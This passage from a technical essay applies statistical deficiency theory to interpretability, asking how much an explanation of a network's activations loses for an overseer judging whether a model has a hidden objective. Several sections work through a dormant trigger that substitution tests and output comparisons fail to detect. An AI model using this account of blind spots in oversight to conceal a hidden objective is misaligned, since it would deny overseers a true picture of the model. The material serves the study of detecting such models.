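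Every linear program has a dual, a companion program with the same optimal value. The dual solution describes the opponent's strategy in the game, so the solver also finds the prior and the loss under which the explanation does worst. This worst case may be as useful to an overseer as the deficiency itself, because they can check whether it resembles any decision problem they expect to face.

The program grows quickly. If Z and H each have 1,000 possible outcomes, the kernel alone has a million entries. The program also needs exact probability tables. Nobody has these for a real network, because its activations are lists of continuous numbers and researchers know its behaviour only from samples.

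### How errors add up

Overseers often read a summary of an explanation rather than the explanation itself. If Y is the summary, then

δ(Y→H) ≤ δ(Y→Z) + δ(Z→H).

The reader can imitate Z from Y and then imitate H from the result. The second step cannot enlarge the error from the first, since applying the same kernel to two distributions never increases the total variation distance between them.

Suppose the summary flips a quarter of the flags in the 0.7/0.3 explanation, which leaves flag rates of 0.6 and 0.4. Its deficiency relative to the explanation is 0.1. Its deficiency relative to the internals is 0.3, which is exactly the sum of that 0.1 and the explanation's own deficiency of 0.2. van Rooyen and Williamson apply the weighted form of this inequality to features that a system builds in layers, where the reconstruction error of the whole stack is at most the sum of its layers' errors.

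An audit repeats observations. Suppose an auditor reads n prompts, and the readings are independent once the state is known. Mariucci describes a kernel for the whole record that applies the single-prompt kernel to each reading separately. If we replace the true readings with imitations one at a time, each replacement changes the distribution of the record by at most the single-prompt deficiency, so

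δ(Zⁿ→Hⁿ) ≤ n δ(Z→H),

where Zⁿ and Hⁿ are the records of n readings.

A deficiency that seems negligible on one prompt can matter in a long audit. Suppose a model's internals contain a signal that appears on 51% of prompts if the model has a hidden objective and on 49% if it is benign. The explanation omits this signal and contains nothing else that helps distinguish the two cases.

| Prompts in the audit | Deficiency of the explanation |
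|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | about 0.08 |
| 2,500 | about 0.34 |
| 10,000 | about 0.48 |

After 10,000 prompts, someone who sees the internals can identify the state with an error rate of about 2%, while someone who sees only the explanation is still guessing. The shortfall grows more slowly than the bound allows, but it ends close to 0.5, the worst possible value for two states.

By contrast, if an explanation keeps even a little evidence about the state, its deficiency becomes small over a long enough audit. Helgeland (1979), in *Additional Observations and Statistical Information in the Case of 1-Parameter Exponential Distributions*, reports Erik Torgersen's result that repetition eventually reveals the state when there are finitely many states and each gives a different distribution of readings. A reader of the 0.7/0.3 explanation who takes a majority vote over 25 prompts identifies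 the state with an error rate below 2%. They can then generate a full record of imitated internals for the state they guessed, so the deficiency is below 0.02, compared with 0.2 for a single prompt.

Independence is a strong assumption here. Models with hidden objectives differ from one another, and an objective that leaves no trace on one prompt may leave none on the next. The kernel for single prompts would then produce records that vary too much from prompt to prompt, and the bound of n times the single-prompt deficiency need not hold.

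Deficiency can also measure what one more observation is worth. Le Cam (1974), in *On the Information Contained in Additional Observations*, used it to compare a record of observations with a longer one. Suppose the unknown is the rate at which a model's internals raise a flag, which can be any number from 0 to 1. Helgeland's bound for this case, converted to total variation, is that one more prompt after the first n adds at most 1/(n + 1) to the value of the record. The hundredth prompt can therefore reduce the overseer's expected loss by at most 0.01. Helgeland suggests comparing such a figure with the cost of the observation. Le Cam found, however, that when describing the unknown takes infinitely many numbers, the value of one more observation may never fall towards zero.

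### When features must serve every unknown

Each of these deficiencies concerns one chosen unknown, such as whether a model has a hidden objective. A theorem by van Rooyen and Williamson also quantifies the shortfall for features that must serve every unknown.

Let x be a data point drawn from a known distribution, and let φ be a possibly random rule that turns x into features. Van Rooyen and Williamson say that φ has quality ε if using the features instead of the data raises the Bayes risk by at most ε‖L‖, where ‖L‖ is the largest absolute value of the loss L. This bound must hold for every loss, every set of actions, and every combination of unknown, experiment and prior that gives the data their known distribution. By their theorem, φ has quality ε if and only if some decoder rebuilds x from its features with error probability at most ε/2.

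The factor of ½ comes from the scale of the loss. A loss with ‖L‖ = 1 can run from −1 to 1, twice the width of the range from 0 to 1. Subtracting ½ from a loss between 0 and 1 leaves every comparison of risks unchanged and makes ‖L‖ at most ½, so quality ε means an excess risk of at most ε/2. If we write η for ε/2, the theorem becomes that the excess Bayes risk is at most η in every decision problem if and only if a decoder can rebuild the data with an error probability of at most η.

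Both directions have short proofs. A person with such a decoder can rebuild the data and act on the result. They take the same action as someone with the data unless the decoder fails, and a failure raises their loss by at most 1. For the converse, let the unknown be x itself, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a correct one. A person with the data never errs, so the excess risk with the features is exactly the probability that the best decoder fails.

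The theorem counts a reconstruction as wrong if it differs from the original at all. That makes it hard to apply to the text descriptions of activations, because reconstructions from them almost never match the original numbers exactly. The probability of error is also an average over the data. If 1% of activations come from models with a hidden objective, a decoder with a 1% error rate could fail on every one of them. The theorem still holds, because the expected loss rises by at most 0.01, but that bound is of little use to an overseer whose task is to find those models.

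A sufficient statistic is enough for a single unknown, and less information may be enough if the loss is also fixed. Van Rooyen and Williamson give the example of a measurement that varies normally around a mean of either −1 or 1. If both values are equally likely and both errors carry the same loss, the sign of the measurement is enough to make the best decision. If one error carries a greater loss, the best threshold moves away from zero and the sign is no longer enough.

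## Which signals and unknowns should be compared in a neural network?

Deficiency is defined only for a chosen unknown S, signal H from the internals, and explanation Z. In the running case, S was whether a model has a hidden objective and H was a flag. For a real network, H could be one activation, the activations at every layer, or those activations together with the parameters, and S need not be a fact about the model. The same explanation of the same activation can have a deficiency of 0 or 1/2 depending on these choices.

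### Three choices of state

The state can be the input, in which case the deficiency measures how much of the activation's information about the input the explanation leaves out. Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?*, make this choice to compare embedders, which are models that turn a text or a molecule into a list of numbers. They average the error over inputs, so theirs is a weighted deficiency. They prove that replacing one embedder with another raises the lowest achievable error rate by at most the deficiency in every classification task whose labels depend only on the input, such as whether a text is about chemistry. This result doesn't cover the overseer's main question, whether the model has a hidden objective, because the answer doesn't depend on the text the model is reading.

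Another possible state is the model's output. The deficiency then measures whether the explanation keeps the information that later layers use to compute that output. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* in effect uses this state, because it assumes that a complete set of concepts is a sufficient statistic for the model's prediction. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* instead uses the correct label, which tests how useful a representation is for a task rather than how the model uses it.

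The state can also include the outputs that a model would give under interventions, in which a researcher overwrites part of an activation and lets the remaining layers run. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses an example in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the state is the list of outputs under a chosen set of interventions, a complete explanation has to let a reader predict "Sacramento" after the substitution as reliably as "Austin" without it.

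The state can also be which of several models the overseer faces, as in the running case. The signal is then a set of activations recorded on some prompts, and the deficiency measures how much harder it is to distinguish the models using the explanation than using those activations.

### An activation that holds two bits

Suppose an activation holds two independent bits, u and v, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The later layers output u and don't use v. H is the pair (u, v), and the explanation Z contains only u.

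If the state is the input, it fixes both bits, u and v. A reader of Z knows u but has to guess v, and any guessing rule is wrong at least half the time for one of the two values of v. Because each state determines H, the total variation equals the probability of a wrong guess, so δ(Z→H) = 1/2. By the randomisation theorem, for some decisions, such as naming v, the reader's worst-case expected loss must be 1/2 higher with Z than with H.

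If the state is the output, v is still a fair coin once the state is known. The reader can copy u and toss a fair coin for v, which gives exactly the distribution of H in both states, so the deficiency is 0.

Now suppose that a trigger appears in a share q of prompts and makes the later layers output v instead of u. Those layers detect the trigger by another route, so this activation contains no information about it. When u and v agree, which happens half the time, a reader of H knows the output for certain. A reader of Z can never be certain, because the output differs from u with probability q/2. The deficiency is q/4 for any q up to 2/3, so it is only 0.0025 for a trigger in 1% of prompts. But if the state is the output on prompts that contain the trigger, u provides no information about it and the deficiency is 1/2.

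Finally, suppose an overseer has to tell apart two models that differ only in their later layers. In one model these layers never use v, while in the other they use it when the trigger appears. Both models compute this activation in the same way, so H has the same distribution in both states, and the overseer cannot tell the models apart even with a perfect account of the activation.

| State | Deficiency of "u" relative to (u, v) |
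|---|---|
| The input | 1/2 |
| The output, with no trigger | 0 |
| The output, with a trigger in a share q of prompts | q/4 |
| The output on prompts with the trigger | 1/2 |
| Which of the two models it is | 0 |

The last zero doesn't show that the explanation is informative. A blank page would also have a deficiency of 0, because H doesn't help answer this question and the page's reader could imitate it exactly by drawing u and v at random. If H were the parameters of the later layers, it would be enough to identify the model, and the explanation's deficiency would be 1/2. An overseer who gets a small deficiency should therefore check that R(H), the Bayes risk with the internals, is also low.

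### What a model encodes and what it uses

In the version without a trigger, the activation encodes v but the model does not use it. Researchers usually look for encoded information with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from activations. A probe could recover v perfectly. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Ravichander and colleagues that probes can be highly accurate even for properties a model does not need for its task.

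A model can also encode information that does not appear in its answers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when given text descriptions of its own activations than when given the document.

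To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to remove or change it. In amnesic probing, a 2021 method by Elazar and colleagues, researchers fit a probe for a property, delete the directions the probe relies on, and repeat. Barez and colleagues describe the last step as running the model on the altered activation and measuring how its behaviour changes. As a control, Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports their conclusion that a probe's accuracy is not correlated with how important the property is to the task.

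These tests can mislead in both directions. A deletion may lower the model's performance by damaging unrelated information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that, under the standard set by later work, an intervention must remove all of the target property and change nothing else.

A deletion may also have no effect because the model holds the same information elsewhere. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studied models that infer a task from examples in the prompt. Probes identified the task with 100% accuracy, yet copying the activation at a single position into another run never transferred the task. Transfer required changing the activations at nearly all positions together.

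The result also depends on what replaces the original value. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the correct answer's lead over the alternative by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. These values hardly vary between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53.

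The model depends on these neurons, but they carry very little information about which question it is answering. A constant counts as no information when measuring deficiency, because a reader can fill it in without an explanation. An explanation could therefore be complete about the input without mentioning these neurons, even though the model needs them to answer.

Questions about what a model would have done are harder still. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside each correct option, then one question with the mark beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. A second language model then had to judge from a description of an activation whether the mark had influenced the answer. In an earlier evaluation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked only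 whether the marks pointed to correct answers, which is a fact about the text.

Scores on the new test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and better versions of the method did not raise them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about such counterfactuals. If so, no better description of the activation would help, as in the case of the two models with identical activations.

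### The substitution test

A substitution test checks whether an explanation keeps what the later layers use. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on an input, and record the activation h and the output distribution p.
2. Turn the explanation back into an activation ĥ, for example with a reconstructor or by adding up the features that the explanation lists.
3. Put ĥ in the place of h, run the remaining layers and record the new output distribution p̂.
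4. Compare p with p̂, and average the difference over many inputs.

If step 4 uses total variation, the average total variation is an upper bound on the weighted deficiency of the explanation relative to the model's output. Here the input is the state and the output is the signal to imitate, so steps 2 and 3 form a kernel from the explanation to the output. In a language model, the bound holds only if the test replaces the layer's activations at every position in the text. Otherwise the remaining layers can still get information about the input from the unreplaced positions, so the kernel effectively depends on the state as well as the explanation.

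Researchers usually choose other measures. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two next-token distributions, and *Mind the Tail* (2026) reports the same divergence for an image classifier, along with the drop in accuracy. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses the average loss C in predicting the next token:

(C with ĥ − C with zeros) / (C with h − C with zeros).

A score of 1 means that the substitution leaves the average loss unchanged. But some predictions may have improved while others got worse, so it does not show that the model behaves the same way.

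A change can also count as an error under one measure and an improvement under another. The autoencoder in *ScopeSAE* (2026) produces reconstructions that give more probability to the correct next token than the original activations do, which lowers the loss but raises the divergence. *ScopeSAE* argues that the higher divergence is not a sign of a bad reconstruction. This is reasonable if the aim is to find useful features. For an overseer, however, the divergence is a fault, because an explanation that implies better answers than the model gives would hide some of the model's mistakes.

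A variant of the test is to edit the explanation first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with models writing a rhyming couplet, where the description of an activation at the end of the first line pointed to "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. They changed the description to point to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from it and substituted that for the original. Claude Haiku 3.5 then consistently wrote "mouse", but Claude Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. Adding the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to Opus 4.6's activation worked about half the time. The failed substitution is only weak evidence against the description, because the plan for the rhyme may have mattered more at another layer or been spread over several positions.

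Passing the test is also limited evidence. In the two-bit example, a reconstructor that copies u and tosses a coin for v gets a perfect score on prompts without the trigger. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, the average total variation is only 0.0005. The score doesn't reflect information that the later layers ignore, so the test cannot show whether an explanation kept v.

The test also doesn't check whether the explanation is true as a reader would understand it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found cases where the reconstruction depends on the wording of a claim even though the claim is false. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a sentence can carry enough information to identify an activation without describing what the activation does. Suppose the describing model learned to write "Paris" whenever v is 1, and the reconstructor learned to decode it. The pair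 could pass every substitution test, but a person who read "Paris" as a statement about Paris would be misled. The text would still be complete in Blackwell's sense, because an ideal reader knows the code.

### Why continuous activations cause trouble

In a deterministic model, the complete input fixes the activations. If the state is the input, H therefore puts all its probability on a single point for each input. Two such distributions at different points have a total variation distance of 1, however close the points are, so by this measure reconstructing an activation of 0.5 as 0.4999 is as large an error as reconstructing it as 7.

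Suppose an activation can be any number between 0 and 1, and the explanation gives it to two decimal places. Each explanation then covers uncountably many activations, but a kernel can give positive probability to only countably many of them. For some activation, the total variation distance between the kernel's output and the true activation is therefore 1, so the deficiency is 1, the same as for a blank page. The deficiency is this high because it covers every loss, including one that penalises any error in the twentieth decimal place, and few people need that much precision.

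The problem is milder when the state is the identity of the model the overseer faces. The activations then vary with the prompt, so H has a spread-out distribution in each state. But a reconstructor that maps each text to one fixed activation can produce only a countable set of points, and a continuous distribution gives such a set probability 0. The total variation distance between the reconstructed and actual distributions is therefore still 1 unless the reconstructor adds randomness.

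Researchers met a similar problem when measuring how much information a layer keeps about the input. A standard measure is the mutual information between input and layer. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that in many deterministic networks this quantity is infinite for continuous inputs and does not depend on the network's parameters for discrete inputs. The network can encode the input in arbitrarily fine variations of the activation, so even a narrow layer loses almost no information.

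**Added noise.** One remedy is to add random noise to the activation before comparing. If the noise is normal with standard deviation β, two activations a distance d apart have a total variation distance of

2Φ(d / 2β) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is about 0.04 for d = 0.1β, 0.38 for d = β and 0.95 for d = 4β, so a closer reconstruction now gets a better score. Small errors still add up when an activation has many numbers. If each number is off by 0.1β, the distance is β for 100 numbers and 10β for 10,000, and at 10β the total variation is practically 1.

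The result depends on β, so the noise needs a justification. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adds noise at each hidden layer, as part of the network itself. In networks that classified handwritten digits, noise with β below 0.1 hardly changed the accuracy, and the learned representations were similar to those of a noiseless network. *Estimating Differential Entropy under Gaussian Convolutions* (2018) reports that performance was best with some noise, which suggests a way to choose β. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) argues that even with added noise, such measurements mostly reflect the geometry of the activations, and the formula above is also a rescaled distance.

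**Coarser signals.** Another remedy is to sort the activations into bins and compare only the bins. This makes the signals discrete, but two nearly equal values on either side of a bin boundary still count as completely different. Ten bins for each of 100 numbers also give 10¹⁰⁰ possible cells, far too many to estimate probabilities for. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) describes this growth with dimension as a weakness of binning. A signal chosen for its meaning, such as the flag in the running case, avoids both problems, but the deficiency then doesn't measure what that signal leaves out.

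A third remedy is the substitution test, which makes the comparison at the model's output. A language model's output is a probability distribution over next tokens, and a small change in an activation usually changes that distribution only slightly. The test needs no choice of noise or bins, and it counts errors in proportion to their effect on behaviour.

The two-bit example shows what each remedy can lose. If changing v moves the activation by 4β, the noisy comparison still detects an explanation that omits v. If the change moves it by only 0.1β, the noise nearly erases v, although the later layers of the noiseless model could still use it. Bins keep v only if they are fine enough to separate its two values. Comparing outputs misses v entirely unless the test prompts include the trigger. For an overseer worried about a dormant objective, the noisy comparison seems safer than the output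 comparison if β is small relative to any difference the later layers could use.

### Explanations that disagree but pass the same tests

Several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on logical functions so they could enumerate the candidate explanations. They call two explanations incompatible if both explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

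Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit as if it were a separate network and found 85 that made no errors. They then assigned logic gates to the neurons in these circuits and found an average of about 536 consistent assignments per circuit.

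Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that could implement them. They tested each candidate match with interchange interventions, in which they took a neuron's value on one input, inserted it while the network processed another, and made the matching change in the algorithm. A match is perfect if the network and the algorithm give the same output after every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, at least one for each algorithm.

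The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the count but did not make the explanation unique. Preferring the simplest explanation does not guarantee a unique one either, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a symmetry of the model exchanges two equally minimal explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out a trivial source of non-uniqueness, which is that adding a variable that never affects the output leaves an explanation just as faithful. The bit v, without its trigger, is such a variable.

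Related results now exist for language models, which matters because toy networks might be unusual. Yavuz took a group of 12 neurons that could together switch a model's answer to two-step questions, and tested every subset of the group. Sometimes two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions where the full group switched the answer in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third.

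In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits' structure varied with how common the copied words were, but the circuits worked about equally well on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. So some of the apparent differences between circuits may come from the search method. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, found that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

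Whether non-uniqueness matters depends on the state. A reader who knows the input can work out the output from any of the 85 XOR circuits, so all of them are equally good for decisions about the output, and Blackwell's theory ranks all sufficient signals equally. But an overseer may want to know what will happen if someone deletes a particular neuron. One circuit may include that neuron while another does not, and the overseer would then get different answers from them. Adding the outputs under such deletions to the state would distinguish the circuits. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest stricter criteria that would require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out.

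Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, build this dependence into their definition of a faithful explanation. They require that a reader be able to rebuild what each explained component does, to within a tolerance ε:

d(component, rebuilt component) ≤ ε.

The user chooses the metric d and the inputs on which to evaluate it, so faithfulness is "relative rather than absolute". Among the explanations that meet the tolerance, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the least complex. They distinguish explanations that match only the model's outputs from those that also match its internal steps. They also distinguish tests on naturally occurring data from tests on data produced by interventions, and only the tests with interventions show that an explanation gets the causes right.

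In the two-bit example, suppose the component is the later layers and the explanation is "they output u". Let d be the share of inputs on which the explanation is wrong. On ordinary prompts, d is 0. If the trigger appears in a share q of prompts, d is q/2, and if a researcher inserts the trigger into every prompt, d is 1/2. With a tolerance of 0.01, the explanation passes if the trigger appears in no more than 2% of prompts.

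Deficiency leaves fewer choices to make, because its metric is always total variation and its ordinary version always takes the worst state, though only among the states someone has listed. If the state is the output on ordinary prompts, the explanation "they output u" has a deficiency of 0, and no calculation on those prompts will reveal the trigger.

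## How does the answer depend on what errors cost?

Changing the losses assigned to errors can reverse the ranking of signals A and B. A flags half of the models with a hidden objective and no benign ones, while B flags all the models with a hidden objective and half of the benign ones. Suppose the two kinds of model are equally common, and the loss is 1 for missing a hidden objective and 0.2 for holding a benign model (a false alarm).

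An overseer with A holds every flagged model. An unflagged model has a hidden objective with probability 1/3, so approving it has an expected loss of 1/3, while holding it has an expected loss of 2/3 × 0.2, or about 0.13. The overseer therefore holds every model, flagged or not, at an average loss of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. With B, the overseer can safely approve the unflagged models and hold the rest. The only loss comes from holding benign models that B flags, which are a quarter of all models, so the average loss is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

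If the losses are swapped, holding a benign model has a loss of 1 and approving a model with a hidden objective has a loss of 0.2. An overseer with A holds the flagged models and approves the others, which misses a hidden objective in a quarter of all models and gives an expected loss of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. With B, a flagged model is benign with probability 1/3, so holding it has an expected loss of 1/3 and approving it has an expected loss of only 2/3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.13. The overseer therefore approves every model, for an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

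| Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Bayes risk with A | Bayes risk with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In the top row A is worth no more than a blank page, and in the bottom row the same is true of B.

### One loss, a class of losses and all losses

An explanation is complete for one loss if R(Z) = R(H) under that loss and a stated prior. It is complete for a class of losses and priors if the equality holds for all of them. Completeness for all losses is Blackwell sufficiency, which is a much stronger claim than either.

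In the earlier example of three prompts, the flag rate is 0.9 for a model with a hidden objective and 0.1 for a benign model. Let H be the full record, and let the explanation be one line stating whether most of the prompts raised a flag. With equal priors, the probability of a hidden objective is about 0.001 after no flags, 0.1 after one, 0.9 after two and 0.999 after three. The explanation doesn't distinguish no flags from one, or two flags from three.

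An overseer should hold a model when the probability of a hidden objective exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm).

If this threshold lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the merged readings call for the same action, so an overseer does as well with the explanation as with the record. With equal priors, the explanation is complete for every overseer who considers neither error more than nine times as bad as the other. But if a miss has a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 0.05, the threshold is about 0.048, and an overseer with the record should hold a model after a single flag. An overseer with the explanation approves such models, which raises the Bayes risk from 0.0073 to 0.0147.

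The audit demonstration by Guo and colleagues uses a single loss. A judgement about a model's training data scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The three most important sparse autoencoder features gave an ideal reasoner about 96% of the improvement available on this task. That figure might be much lower for an overseer who considers a miss twenty times as bad as a false alarm.

### V-shaped scoring rules

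With two states, checking every loss is easier than it sounds. A scoring rule scores a reported probability according to what turns out to be true, and it is proper if honest reports earn the highest expected score. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that every decision problem has an equivalent proper scoring rule. The score for a reported belief is the actual payoff from the action that is best under that belief.

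A V-shaped scoring rule depends only on which side of one threshold t the report falls. Written as a loss, it charges 1 − t for a miss and t for a false alarm, so the best policy is to hold a model when the probability p of a hidden objective exceeds t. The expected loss of the best action is

c(p, t) = min(p(1 − t), (1 − p)t) = ½(p + t − 2pt) − ½|p − t|.

The absolute value gives the rule its V shape. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) defines the family by a term of the form −|p − v| and calls v the tip. The rest of the formula is a straight line in p, which doesn't affect comparisons because the posteriors from any signal average to the prior.

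These rules generate all decision problems with two states. Suppose a decision has finitely many actions, and plot its lowest expected loss against p. The graph consists of straight segments, and its slope drops wherever the best action changes. Adding up one V-shaped loss for each bend, multiplied by the drop in slope, reproduces the graph up to a straight line. For a fixed prior it follows that

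R(Z) − R(H) = k₁g(t₁) + k₂g(t₂) + …,

where the tᵢ are the beliefs at which the best action changes, the kᵢ are the drops in slope, and g(t) is the gap in Bayes risk under the V-shaped loss with threshold t.

For example, suppose both errors carry a loss of 1 and the overseer can also order a further audit, which carries a loss of 0.05 and leads to the right decision. The overseer should approve below a probability of 0.05, hold above 0.95 and order the audit in between. The slope drops by 1 at both thresholds. The one-line explanation of the three-prompt record has a gap of 0.00675 at each threshold, so it raises the Bayes risk by 0.0135, from 0.0145 to 0.028.

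If one signal does at least as well as another on every V-shaped rule, it is therefore Blackwell sufficient for the other. Guo and colleagues credit this result to Hu and Wu. An overseer who doesn't know what errors cost can check a range of thresholds. A grid is enough in practice because the gap g(t) never changes by more than t does. With thresholds 0.01 apart, the largest gap on the grid is within 0.005 of the true maximum.

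Guo and colleagues recommend this kind of check when the payoff is ambiguous, and give the example of doctors who weigh a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients. Their robust measure is the smallest value that information has at any threshold from 0 to 1. This is always zero, because no signal can help a person whose threshold is 0 or 1, so the measure is useful only if someone chooses a narrower range.

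The threshold equal to the prior is a poor test on its own, though it is a natural choice. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) proves that, among scoring rules with bounded payments, a V-shaped rule with its threshold at the prior gives a signal the largest gain over no signal. With equal priors, that threshold is 0.5, where A and B tie.

### The gap between A and B

We can combine the prior and the costs into one weight on the bad state. If π is the share of models with a hidden objective, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, the weight is

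w = πM / (πM + (1 − π)F).

Dividing the Bayes risk by πM + (1 − π)F gives the lowest possible value of w × (miss rate) + (1 − w) × (false-alarm rate). For the two signals this is

A: min(w/2, 1 − w)  and  B: min((1 − w)/2, w).

A's value minus B's is 0 at w = 0, falls to −1/6 at w = 1/3, rises through 0 at w = 1/2 to a peak of 1/6 at w = 2/3, and falls back to 0 at w = 1. When a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 0.2, with equal priors, w is 5/6 and the difference is 1/12. Multiplying this by πM + (1 − π)F = 0.6 gives the difference of 0.05 in the first row of the table.

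The peak equals δ(A→B), which the search over kernels also put at 1/6, and the depth of the trough equals δ(B→A). This agreement is no accident. Jenčová (2011), in *Comparison of quantum binary experiments*, restates a 1970 theorem by Torgersen that decisions with two actions are enough to determine the deficiency between two-state experiments. For a number u ≥ 0, let f(u) be the highest value of (detection rate) − u × (false-alarm rate) that any rule can reach with a signal. A's deficiency relative to B is at most ε exactly when, for every u,

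f(u) for A ≥ f(u) for B − (1 + u)ε.

The weight w = 2/3 corresponds to u = 1/2, where f is 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. So ε must be at least 0.25/1.5 = 1/6, and no other value of u gives a larger lower bound.

The same number appears in the graph that Torgersen's *Monotone Likelihood, Powerfunction Diagrams and Selection* uses for two-state experiments, which plots the highest detection rate a signal allows against the false-alarm rate. A's graph is a straight line from (0, 0.5) to (1, 1), while B's rises from (0, 0) to a corner at (0.5, 1) and then stays flat. B's corner has to move 1/6 to the right and 1/6 down to reach A's line.

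An overseer with a fixed prior may be unable to lose that much. With equal priors and losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss under A can exceed that under B by at most 0.125, which happens when a miss has a loss of 1 and a false alarm has a loss of 0.5. This maximum is the weighted deficiency for equal priors.

### Three or more states

With two states, one number describes a belief, so the function behind a proper scoring rule has one variable, as *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) sets out. With three states, beliefs fill a triangle, and sums of V-shaped rules no longer give the loss for every decision problem. A V-shaped rule on the triangle bends along a straight line from edge to edge. The loss for naming which of three states is true bends along three lines that each run from an edge to the middle, and no sum of V-shaped rules has that shape.

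Blackwell showed in 1953 that all his ways of comparing experiments agree when there are two states. With more states, comparing only decisions with a limited number of actions is in general a weaker test. Suppose the internals reveal whether a model is benign, has a minor hidden objective or has a serious one, and the explanation is a blank page. In a decision with two actions, the reader can toss a coin and lose at most 1/2 on average. If the task is to name the state, even the best guessing strategy is wrong two thirds of the time in the worst case, so the deficiency is 2/3.

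Checking the states two at a time is not enough either. Signal C, which flags the three kinds of model with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1, is sufficient for the barely informative signal D on every pair of states, but not on all three together. Torgersen adds that, for any m, two experiments can be equivalent on every set of m states but not overall.

Jenčová notes that if Z comes from H alone, two-action decisions are enough to test whether Z is sufficient, whatever the number of states. If the test fails, these decisions don't give the size of the deficiency.

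The other exception applies when states and actions are ordered. Suppose more serious objectives call for stricter actions, and the loss never falls as the chosen action moves further from the right one. Torgersen calls such decisions monotone. He proves that comparing pairs of states is enough for such decisions if stronger readings of the replacement signal always favour more serious states. C meets this condition, so it can replace D in every monotone decision. C fails at singling out minor objectives, but that is not a monotone decision.

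### Log loss

Log loss applies when the overseer has to report a probability for each state. The loss is −log of the probability the overseer gave to the true state. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The best report is the posterior. If Z comes from H alone, someone who has H learns nothing more from Z, and the excess log loss of the explanation is

E[log P(S | H) − log P(S | Z)] = I(S; H | Z).

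The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who knows Z would still learn about S from H. It is also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior given Z to the posterior given H. Van Rooyen and Williamson prove a general version in which the excess under any loss is an average divergence between these two posteriors, and the loss determines which divergence. If Z also draws on other evidence, such as training records, I(S; H | Z) is instead the gain from adding H to Z.

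In the original running example, where 10% of models have a hidden objective and the explanation passes on half of the alarms, the excess log loss is about 0.091 nats. If the excess were zero, H and S would be independent given Z. The explanation would then be complete for every loss, provided the prior gives each state some probability.

### From log loss to classification error

For the same prior, a small excess log loss also limits the excess under every loss function with values between 0 and 1. A person with an explanation z takes the action a(z), which is best for the posterior given z, while a person with one of the readings h that could have produced z takes a(h).

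The posteriors given h average to the posterior given z. The average expected loss of a(z) is therefore the same whichever of these posteriors we use. Under the posterior given z, a(z) does at least as well as a(h). So the excess loss is at most the average change in the expected loss of a(h) when we replace the posterior given h by the posterior given z. Because losses lie between 0 and 1, that change is at most the total variation (TV) between the two posteriors, so

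R(Z) − R(H) ≤ E[TV(P(S | H), P(S | Z))].

Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats. By Jensen's inequality, an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. Together they give

R(Z) − R(H) ≤ √(I(S; H | Z) / 2).

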